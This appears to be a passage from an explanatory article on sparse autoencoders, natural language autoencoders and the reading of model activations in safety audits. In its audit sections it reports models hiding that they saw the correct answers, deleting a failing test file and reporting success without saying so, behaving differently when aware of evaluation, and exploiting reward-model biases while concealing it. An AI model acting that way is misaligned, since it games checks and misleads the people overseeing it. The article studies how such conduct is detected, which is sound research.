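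The researchers also compared people's accuracy at finding intruders with two tests of written labels for the same latents. In the first test, a language model uses the label to judge whether a highlighted word activates the latent. In the second, it judges whether anything in the text does. People's accuracy had a correlation of 0.69 with the first test and 0.50 with the second. Part of the mismatch is noise, since people saw only 10 to 20 sets per latent, but some latents may also be easier to recognise than to describe.

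A stricter version of the test for the turtle neuron would show raters only pictures of PhDs that activate it, then ask them whether a new picture of a turtle or one of a frog also activates it. If they reliably chose the turtle, they would probably have found something that turtles and PhDs share.

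## Whether sparse autoencoder latents avoid the problem

All of these tests are meant to describe individual neurons. If CLIP stores features as directions across many neurons, a single neuron may be the wrong unit to describe, and a better unit might respond to turtles or to PhDs but not to both. Sparse autoencoders are the best-known attempt to find such units.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

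Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of one layer of a finished model. An encoder turns those activations into a longer list of latents, most of which are zero for any given input. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from the list. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the activation of latent i is

fᵢ = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + c)ᵢ

and the rebuilt activations are

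x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here x holds the layer's activations, Wₑ, b and c are numbers fixed in training, and dᵢ is the latent's direction, a list of numbers with length 1. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the latents, and λ sets its weight. Many later autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest latents for each input.

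The two-neuron code for turtles (1,0), PhDs (1,1) and ladders (0,1) shows how this could separate turtles from PhDs. Suppose the autoencoder has one latent pointing in each of these three directions. It could reconstruct a PhD's activations perfectly by switching on the turtle and ladder latents, each with an activation of 1, for a total of 2. It could do so equally well with the PhD latent alone, with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Training favours the PhD latent because the penalty is lower.

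A suitable encoder is easy to write down. If the turtle latent outputs max(0, A − B), it is active for a turtle and inactive for a PhD or a ladder, even though neuron A responds equally to turtles and PhDs. A PhD latent that outputs √2 × max(0, A + B − 1) is active only for the PhD. This encoder makes mistakes only on the rare pictures that show more than one of these things.

The training objective of a sparse autoencoder does not refer to meaning. Someone still has to look at what activates each latent and write a label, which involves all the difficulties of labelling a neuron.

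### The early case for latents

Before they settled on autoencoders, Bricken and colleagues tried to train language models without superposition, in some cases by letting only one neuron be active at a time. The neurons were still polysemantic. The researchers explain this with a single on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of text, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the model can predict that word but has to guess among the other three the rest of the time, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two kinds, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore leads to better predictions, even without superposition.

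They then trained autoencoders on a language model with one layer of 512 neurons. Their main autoencoder had 4,096 latents, and the one for Arabic script drew on many neurons, 27 of them with a weight of at least 0.1. Only one neuron had any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and only one of those examples was Arabic. Someone who examined the model neuron by neuron would probably have missed that it represents Arabic script.

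One of the researchers also rated how interpretable latents and neurons were, without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activations. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not suggest what it represented. The median latent scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. In an automated test, Claude used a unit's label to predict which words the unit makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

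When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the layer's benefit to its predictions. The autoencoder's training doesn't use the model's output, so this result and the effects of individual latents are independent evidence that the latents matter to the model's computation. The results are good evidence that latents are easier to understand than neurons, at least in a very small model, but they don't show that each latent represents one concept.

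### Dictionary size and random seed

Researchers choose how many latents a sparse autoencoder has, and that choice affects which latents appear. With 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. With 4,096 latents they found three, and with 16,384 they found many more. They call this feature splitting. Using more latents might similarly replace a turtle latent with latents for sea turtles, tortoises and cartoon turtles, so we cannot determine how many concepts CLIP has by counting latents.

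Splitting can also reveal a pattern that people would not have guessed. Of the three base64 latents, one fired more on letters and another more on digits, but the third seemed to follow no rule. The researchers eventually noticed that it fires on base64 that decodes to ordinary text. The latent had looked arbitrary because few people can read base64. On the nameless-concept view, people may be making the same kind of mistake about the turtle neuron.

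Bricken and colleagues think splitting may be fairly harmless. They conjecture that there is an ideal set of features, many of them very similar, and that a small dictionary represents the same features more coarsely. If they are right, choosing the "correct" number of latents matters less than it seems, and a small dictionary is a useful summary.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that any one dictionary of latents is the right one. Leask inserts latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some of them improve the reconstruction, which means the smaller dictionary was missing information. Leask also trains a second autoencoder on the directions of the first one's latents, and finds that latents from large dictionaries are often combinations of latents from smaller ones rather than basic units. A "sea turtle" latent,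 for example, might combine "turtle" and "ocean". Leask still considers autoencoders potentially useful and suggests choosing their size to suit the task.

The latents an autoencoder learns also depend on the random numbers used at the start of training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. Autoencoders with about 131,000 latents, trained on one layer of a Llama model, shared only about 30% of their latents across seeds. Besides the matching Arabic latents, Bricken and colleagues had found close matches between their two language models for a Hebrew latent (a correlation of 0.92) and a base64 one (0.85), but they had picked those latents because they were easy to analyse. Some latents recur, but many do not, so a latent for both turtles and PhDs that appeared with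 only one seed would be weak evidence of anything in CLIP.

### Absorption

Some latents don't activate on inputs that match their label. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents in Gemma that seem to detect a word's first letter. One of them activates on most words that start with S but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" activates instead and also carries the first-letter information. The researchers call this feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one.

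The researchers checked that the model uses the first-letter information in the "short" latent. This latent points about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main latent does, but it is about five times as active on "short", so it contributes a similar amount. Switching it off weakened the model's preference for the right letter far more than switching off any other latent did. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent, switching it off had no significant effect.

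The sparsity penalty causes this, through the same arithmetic that favoured a separate PhD latent in the two-neuron example. Suppose "animal" and "turtle" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and every turtle picture has both features. Two latents, one for each feature, would have a total activation of 2 on a turtle picture. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions would have an activation of only √2, so the autoencoder can lower its penalty by using that latent for turtles and leaving the animal latent inactive. The penalty falls by the same amount whether the combined latent stands for a new thing or for two things that the model represents separately.

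Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one occurred only with another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not remove it. They regard ordinary splitting as less of a problem. In one autoencoder, one latent responds to words that start with a capital L and another to words that start with a small l, and both are easy to identify.

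Absorption complicates using a sparse autoencoder to test the turtle neuron. Suppose CLIP has a concept with no name that covers turtles, PhDs and several other things. A large autoencoder could learn a turtle latent and a PhD latent that each absorb the broader concept, so that the latent for the broader concept does not activate on turtles or PhDs. The two would then look like unrelated features, even though CLIP groups them.

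### Latents that follow words

A latent can also have one clear trigger that is not a concept. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, which found many shared word forms behind apparently polysemantic neurons, tested whether autoencoders remove the problem. It used 407 words with at least two distinct meanings, such as "bank", and sentences in which people had already marked the intended meaning.

The study first compared how neurons respond to pairs of sentences. In some pairs the same word has different meanings, and in others different words have the same meaning. Across nine language models, sharing a word produced more similar activations than sharing a meaning. In the largest, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning. The difference generally shrank in later layers, as expected if models start from the written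 word and then work out its meaning.

The researchers then sorted neurons by the difference between their average activations for a word's two meanings, divided by the typical spread. They called a neuron sense-selective if the result was above 2, and sense-blind if it was below 0.5 and the neuron was fairly active. Fewer than 1% of neurons in most layers were sense-selective. A simple classifier could identify the meaning 91.1% of the time from sense-selective neurons, 68.9% from random neurons, and 41.9% from sense-blind ones. Part of this gap is expected because the researchers chose the sense-selective and sense-blind groups by how well they separate the meanings. A classifier could identify the word itself about 85% of the time from any of the three groups.

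To test whether the model uses the neurons, they replaced groups of 142 with their average activations in GPT-2 and measured the change in perplexity, where a rise means worse predictions. The results are averages over 53 words:

| Neurons replaced | Text with meaning A | Text with meaning B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for meaning A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for meaning B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
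| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Replacing sense-selective neurons mainly worsened predictions for the matching meaning, while replacing sense-blind neurons had little effect. But replacing random neurons changed the predictions for meaning A more than replacing the neurons selective for A did, so only the result for meaning B is clear. The researchers acknowledge that these effects are small and rely mainly on the comparison of sentence pairs.

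Between 18% and 36% of the autoencoder latents active for these words were sense-blind, depending on the model and layer. Increasing the dictionary for GPT-2 from 32,000 to 128,000 latents made little difference. The study concludes that such latents are monosemantic for a word form, not for a concept. A latent of this kind in CLIP might follow the simple rule of firing for the letters "turtle", and so respond to the written words "turtle" and "turtleneck" even though they name different things.

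However, a latent can be sense-blind without tracking a word's form. A latent for nouns, for example, would respond equally to a river bank and a savings bank. In the study's most striking example, a GPT-2 latent with the automatic label "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale" is sense-blind for 232 of the words, including "foot", "church", "kick" and "cell". It also fires on 47.5% of all inputs. A latent that responds to 232 unrelated words cannot be tracking the form of any one of them, and one that is active nearly half the time will easily meet the test for many words. The example shows that the label is wrong, but we still don't know what the latent represents.

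The researchers do not deny that superposition exists, and they think sense-blind neurons are probably useful before the model has resolved a word's meaning. They recommend checking whether the examples that most strongly activate a latent share a word and, if so, testing the latent on that word's other meanings.

Translation provides a similar test. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) examined a latent in a larger Gemma model labeled "mentions of living rooms". It separated English sentences containing the phrase "living room" from others almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC on French translations was 0.64. When the researchers had the phrase translated into 15 languages, the latent was most active for the English version and did not fire for the French one.

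This latent is too narrow, whereas the turtle neuron seems too broad. If a concept has to be recognisable across different instances, CLIP's Spider-Man neuron, which responds to both pictures and writing, meets that requirement better than a latent that doesn't respond to a living room in French text. The latent may still be part of a good description of Gemma, with other latents covering the other languages.

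Kantamneni and colleagues found the latent while testing whether autoencoders help detect properties of text. Across 113 datasets, adding latents to a set of standard classifiers brought no consistent improvement. They call this one data point and do not consider it a wholesale critique of autoencoders. They tested whether latents are more useful than the original activations, and an autoencoder could fail that test even if each of its latents had a clear meaning.

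### Measuring a match between latents and concepts

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that researchers have been adding tests for autoencoders without saying what a good dictionary should look like. Their ideal is a one-to-one match between latents and concepts, with few latents active at a time. This gives five criteria, which a dictionary for CLIP could fail in different ways:

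| Criterion | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Each latent represents one concept | One latent fires for turtles and PhDs |
| Each concept has one latent | Two latents both represent turtles |
| The latents cover every concept | No latent represents turtles |
| Every latent is in use | A latent never fires |
| Few latents are active per input | A turtle picture activates thousands of latents |

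The size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary affects how well its latents match concepts. If there are fewer latents than concepts, some concepts have no latent or have to share one. If there are more, some latents are idle or duplicate each other.

To measure how well a latent matches a single concept, the researchers give a language model the latent's label and three texts, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the latent's activation range, and ask it to rank the texts by activation. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six. The method also compares latents by dominance, a latent's average share of the total activation. An ordinary average counts every latent equally, even though a few supply a disproportionate share of the activation. In the typical autoencoder, the ten latents that fire most often supply 7.8% of the total.

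The study covers more than 600 autoencoders. The model ordered the texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. Zhang and Wang call this hidden polysemanticity, because an overall average makes the dominant latents look easier to explain than they are. The difference is small, though, and about a third of the autoencoders did not show it. Two of the seven designs showed a slight, non-significant difference in the other direction. A low score can also mean that a latent has one meaning that is hard to put into words. Better evidence comes from 210 autoencoders trained on artificial data with known concepts, where the dominant latents were again less likely to respond to only one concept.

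Dominant latents also duplicate each other more often. In one autoencoder, a latent fires in contexts with "the" and another fires in contexts with possessives such as "whose". In a sample, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only seven times. Their directions were still similar (cosine similarity 0.74), and adding either one to the model's activations made the same word more likely. The researchers call this feature sharding. Someone who labeled these two latents by what activates them would count two concepts, although their effects are nearly the same.

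These criteria make "one concept per latent" easier to test, but they require an existing list of concepts. Zhang and Wang say that the list must have a stated level of detail, and that nobody has a complete one for a language model. A latent that responds to both turtles and PhDs fails the first criterion only if the list has separate entries for the two.

### Autoencoders on untrained models

If latents reveal what a model has learned, an autoencoder should do much worse on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the normal models and on versions with random weights. A language model then labeled 100 latents from each autoencoder and used the labels to judge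 which highlighted words activate each latent.

In many settings, the labels for the random models scored about as well as those for the trained ones. For the largest model, the random and trained results overlapped. The scores fell close to chance only in a control that replaced each word's input numbers with fresh random noise every time the word appeared.

One possible explanation is that the text already has the structure that sparse autoencoders are designed to find. Most words are absent from most texts, so a model's input is a combination of a few items from a long list. Suppose x = Dz, where the sparse vector z records which items are present and D turns it into the model's input. Multiplying by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is still a combination of the same few items. A latent for the word "turtle" could therefore appear in a model that has never learned anything about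 turtles, and its label would be accurate. A high label score shows that the label describes the latent well, but not that training produced the latent or that the model uses it.

Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control, with a more favourable result. When they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model, they found many latents for single words but could not make sense of most of the others. Heap and colleagues also found a clearer gap between random and trained models when the models were small. They stress that their result does not mean autoencoders fail to find learned features. The label scores did not reflect a difference between their trained and random models. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, a sign of more abstract features, while latents in the random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few words.

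### What an autoencoder could show about the turtle neuron

To study the turtle-and-PhD neuron with an autoencoder, researchers would need to train several dictionaries with different sizes and seeds, plus one on a copy of CLIP with random weights. A latent that also appeared in the random copy would be little evidence of what CLIP has learned. Such latents seem less likely for pictures than for text, because a word always enters a language model as the same numbers, whereas two photographs of turtles can have hardly any pixels in common.

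If the dictionaries contained separate latents for turtles and PhDs, the researchers would compare the two latents' directions, leaving out the shared neuron because it makes the directions more similar whatever the reason for the pairing. If they were then no more similar than the directions of random pairs of latents, the best explanation would be that two features share a neuron. If the directions had a common component, it could be an absorbed concept. To test that, the researchers could remove the component and check whether CLIP became worse at matching other pictures that the proposed concept covers.

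The dictionaries might instead contain one latent for both turtles and PhDs. A small dictionary could have too few latents to separate them. It would be more surprising if the shared latent appeared across training seeds in dictionaries large enough to separate sea turtles from tortoises, because those dictionaries would have room for a latent for each subject.

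## Reading internal activations when auditing a model

A wrong label on the turtle-and-PhD neuron would do little harm, but a wrong label can do more when auditors cite a labelled activation as evidence that a model is prejudiced or dishonest. They may wrongly blame a model, remove a useful neuron, or wrongly clear a model because a latent with a worrying label stayed inactive.

### The terrorism and Islam neuron

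Goh and colleagues found a CLIP neuron that responds to images of words such as "terrorism", "attack" and "horror", and to images of "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". On its own, this neuron is as ambiguous as the turtle neuron, because CLIP may associate the two subjects, or two separate features may share a neuron by accident. So the researchers also compared activations across the whole layer, and found a cosine similarity of 0.52 between "Terrorist" and "Muslims".

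This makes an accident much less likely, because the similarity is a sum over all 2,560 neurons. If each word's list of activations is scaled to length 1 and the neuron has the same value v in both lists, it adds v² to the similarity. To account for the whole 0.52, v would have to be about 0.72, and this one neuron would make up 52% of each list's squared length. Goh and colleagues do not report the neuron's share, but anyone with the model could repeat the calculation without that neuron.

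Before the researchers subtracted the average over many words, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" had a similarity of about 0.98, mostly because both were black text on white. An auditor who reported that figure would have greatly overstated the association.

Both measurements use pictures of written words, so they don't show how CLIP treats photographs of people. Goh and colleagues caution that a neuron for a sensitive topic doesn't necessarily make a network prejudiced. For example, they suggest that CLIP's "toxic" neuron, which responds to hate speech, might help the model match hateful images with captions that refute them. To look for biased behaviour, an auditor could show CLIP photographs of the same person with and without a headscarf and compare the scores for captions about terrorism. If the scores differed, lowering the neuron's activation would show how much it contributed to the difference.

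### From an active latent to a deceptive model

Language models raise the same problem. Somebody who reports that a model's "deception latent" fired could be making any of these claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The text mentions deception | Reading the text |
| The model represents deception | The latent responds to varied lies, including lies that contain no words about lying, and not to honest statements that contain such words |
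| The model uses the representation | Changing the latent's activation changes the output as the label predicts, and a random change of the same size does not |
| The model is deceiving | The model had the correct information, gave a misleading answer, and gives a different one when misleading the reader would serve no purpose |

Suppose a user asks a model whether an email that appears to come from a bank is genuine. The email is a scam, and the latent fires on the line about a suspended account. The model isn't deceiving anyone, but it may well represent the email's deception and use that representation, since it goes on to warn the user.

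A language model reads its own earlier output as well as other text. A latent that fires while the model writes an excuse may therefore be responding to the excuse as it would to one in a novel. Researchers could check this by attributing the same passage to another speaker in the model's input. If the latent is equally active, its activation is no evidence about the model's own intentions. An inactive latent does not prove that the model is honest either, because the dictionary may lack the right latent, or a more specific latent may fire in its place.

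### Labelled latents in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and the results of its safety tests. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) was Anthropic's first to use interpretability tools.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes an episode in which the model came across the correct answers to a task and hid this. While the model reasoned that its actions were unintentional, latents for rationalising theft and for "just following orders" were active. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model regarded its explanation as a somewhat disingenuous excuse. Latents for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active as the model chose a confidence interval that was narrow but still plausible.

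The evidence that the model covered up what it had seen is good, but most of it comes from the model's written reasoning, where it discusses how not to raise suspicion. The claim that the model saw its own excuse as disingenuous is weaker and depends more on the latents. The passage reads like an excuse, so a latent that responds to excuses could be active whether or not the model considered this one false. A useful comparison would be a transcript in which a model sees the answers by accident and openly says so.

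In another episode, the model was told to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. A latent for self-aware rule-breaking was active as it deleted the file.

Anthropic also concluded that the model was thinking about how its work would be graded, although the model never mentioned grading. The evidence came from a separate tool that describes activations in words, and its descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens (words or parts of words). Anthropic found no latent for awareness of a grader and suspects that its dictionary was too small to have learned one. That may be right, but it means that the latents could only have supported the conclusion. The researchers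 could check whether any latent responds to text in which a model openly discusses its grader. If none does, the absence of one in this episode means little. The model had also been told in its instructions that most of the reward would come from making the failing tests pass, so some of the descriptions may just reflect the prompt.

Anthropic notes that it did not test whether this awareness affected the model's output. It did run such a test for awareness of being evaluated, using directions found by subtracting the activations on matched prompts, such as one in which an agent recognises a test and one in which it does not. Suppressing these directions in an early version of the model moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with people who wanted to misuse it. Suppressing control directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, had smaller or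 non-significant effects. This is good evidence that the model uses something these directions capture, but it doesn't show that the model used the latents in the two episodes.

According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of the same system card, Anthropic also used latents to search training transcripts. It picked out transcripts in which latents for concepts such as deception reached the 99th percentile of activation, then grouped them and filtered them for concerning behaviour. Suppose such a threshold selects 1,000 of 100,000 transcripts, including 40 of the 50 that involve deception. Then 96% of the selected transcripts involve no deception, but deception is still 80 times as common among them as in the whole collection. The latent is therefore useful for search, though counting all 1,000 transcripts as cases of deception would be misleading.

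In the summary of the later Claude Mythos 5 system card (2026), Anthropic writes that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that interpretability analyses indicate it "is aware that these actions are transgressive". An active latent for rule-breaking would not be enough to support that wording, because it would suggest that the model represents the action as breaking a rule, but not that this representation influences what the model does.

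### Descriptions in place of latents

The tool that produced the descriptions of grading is part of a natural language autoencoder, which describes a whole activation in ordinary sentences instead of splitting it into latents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how it works:

1. The researchers record an activation h, the list of numbers at one layer of the model for one token.
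2. A copy of the model, the activation verbalizer, receives h in place of the numbers for a word and writes a short description z.
3. Another copy, cut off after the layer that h came from, reads only z and tries to rebuild h. This copy is the activation reconstructor (AR).

Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of ‖h − AR(z)‖². The researchers measure accuracy by R², which they call the fraction of variance explained, and their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

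This objective does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. To make them readable, the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained both copies on these lists before the main training, and a penalty then kept the verbalizer's writing close to that style.

The descriptions often contain false statements about the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports that, for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across several tokens.

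One case study shows how easily an auditor could find deception in these descriptions. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. They then estimated which latents had influenced the answer. A latent for numbers ending in 91, active since the model read the question, outweighed one for the tool's 92. The model had apparently worked out the answer itself and gave it more weight than the tool's result. Its reply still gave the user a false impression of what the tool had returned, but a search for the word "deception" would have suggested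 that the model had planned to deceive.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description picks out the right activation. In their example, a description lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The listed words may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the claim about bad news or replacing it with a false one would hardly change the reconstruction score.

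Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more, on average, than deleting false ones. But deleting false claims related to the text also hurt it more than deleting unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the reconstructor rewards closeness to the subject, and that true claims do best because they are usually closest. They also point out that all the deleted claims were about the text, not about what the model was doing.

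*How robust are natural language autoencoders* provides more direct evidence that the score does not depend on truth. It compares two autoencoders for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, one first trained on Claude's sincere descriptions and the other on descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. After the main training, they explained 70% and 68% of the variance respectively, but Claude Opus 4.8 judged 7.6% and 0.7% of their claims about the text to be plausible.

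One possible reason is that even Claude's false descriptions almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which covers the last word, still explained 67% of the variance. The experiment used a small model and little training data, so the rates may not apply to larger models. It also concerned only claims about the text. But it shows that a reconstruction score can be high even when the descriptions are almost entirely false.

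### Checking the descriptions against the model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use experiments as well as the score to test the descriptions. In one experiment, the prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took descriptions of the activation at the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two results to the model's activations made odd answers more common, and worked better than adding a random direction. They see this as evidence that the descriptions capture a belief the model holds before it chooses a number. They also report that the behaviour is brittle and does not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

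Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice but doubt that this makes it a belief. Adding the direction may work like adding a line to the prompt that says even numbers bring a penalty. Researchers could test this by adding the same direction when a user asks for any whole number and the prompt contains no formula. If the answers became mostly odd, the direction would be supplying its own instruction. If the answers didn't change, it would more likely be altering something the model already represented. Either way, the evidence comes from changing the model and observing its output, and a reconstruction score can't replace that evidence.

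The disagreement matters most when nobody can observe the truth, such as whether a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if any description referred to an evaluation. The rate was generally higher for evaluations than for ordinary use, and it fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations that they rewrote to look more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a state tracking artificial wording or benchmark format would behave the same way.

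Some of the descriptions fit their objection. One that counted as aware reads "Consistent with swebench task format", a reference to a well-known set of programming problems. A model can recognise that format without believing that anyone is testing it. Two of 50 transcripts from ordinary programming work also counted as aware, but both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the text itself mentioned the subject.

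Anthropic's announcement for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders: Turning Claude's thoughts into text* (2026), reports that the descriptions indicate awareness on 26% of those programming problems. The technical paper warns against reading such rates as the strength or frequency of a belief, partly because the rule of counting a transcript if any one of 50 tokens is flagged is arbitrary. If the method had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly flagging each token, it would flag 4.9% of transcripts through error alone. The announcement does caution that descriptions can be wrong, and that Anthropic tries to confirm findings by other methods before fully trusting them.

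An auditing game offers a better test because the researchers knew the answer. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned from invented documents about supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It had also learned to exploit those biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents then had to discover the motive behind the odd behaviour. Without access to the training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, such as a latent for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of exploiting a reward model. So some of the natural language autoencoder's descriptions were right about a motive that the labelled latents did not reveal. But most attempts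 still failed, and in a real audit nobody would have the answer to check a description against.

Šekrst and Geld propose keeping the method and changing how auditors report its results. In each description, auditors would separate the words that identify an activation from the words about its role, and they would treat any claim about its role as a hypothesis until an intervention supported it. The reconstructor makes a first check easy. For example, an auditor could change "planning to mislead the user" to "noticing a mismatch" and see whether the rebuilt activation changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim about planning. If it does, the auditor can add the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's activations and see whether the model becomes more likely to mention the mismatch.
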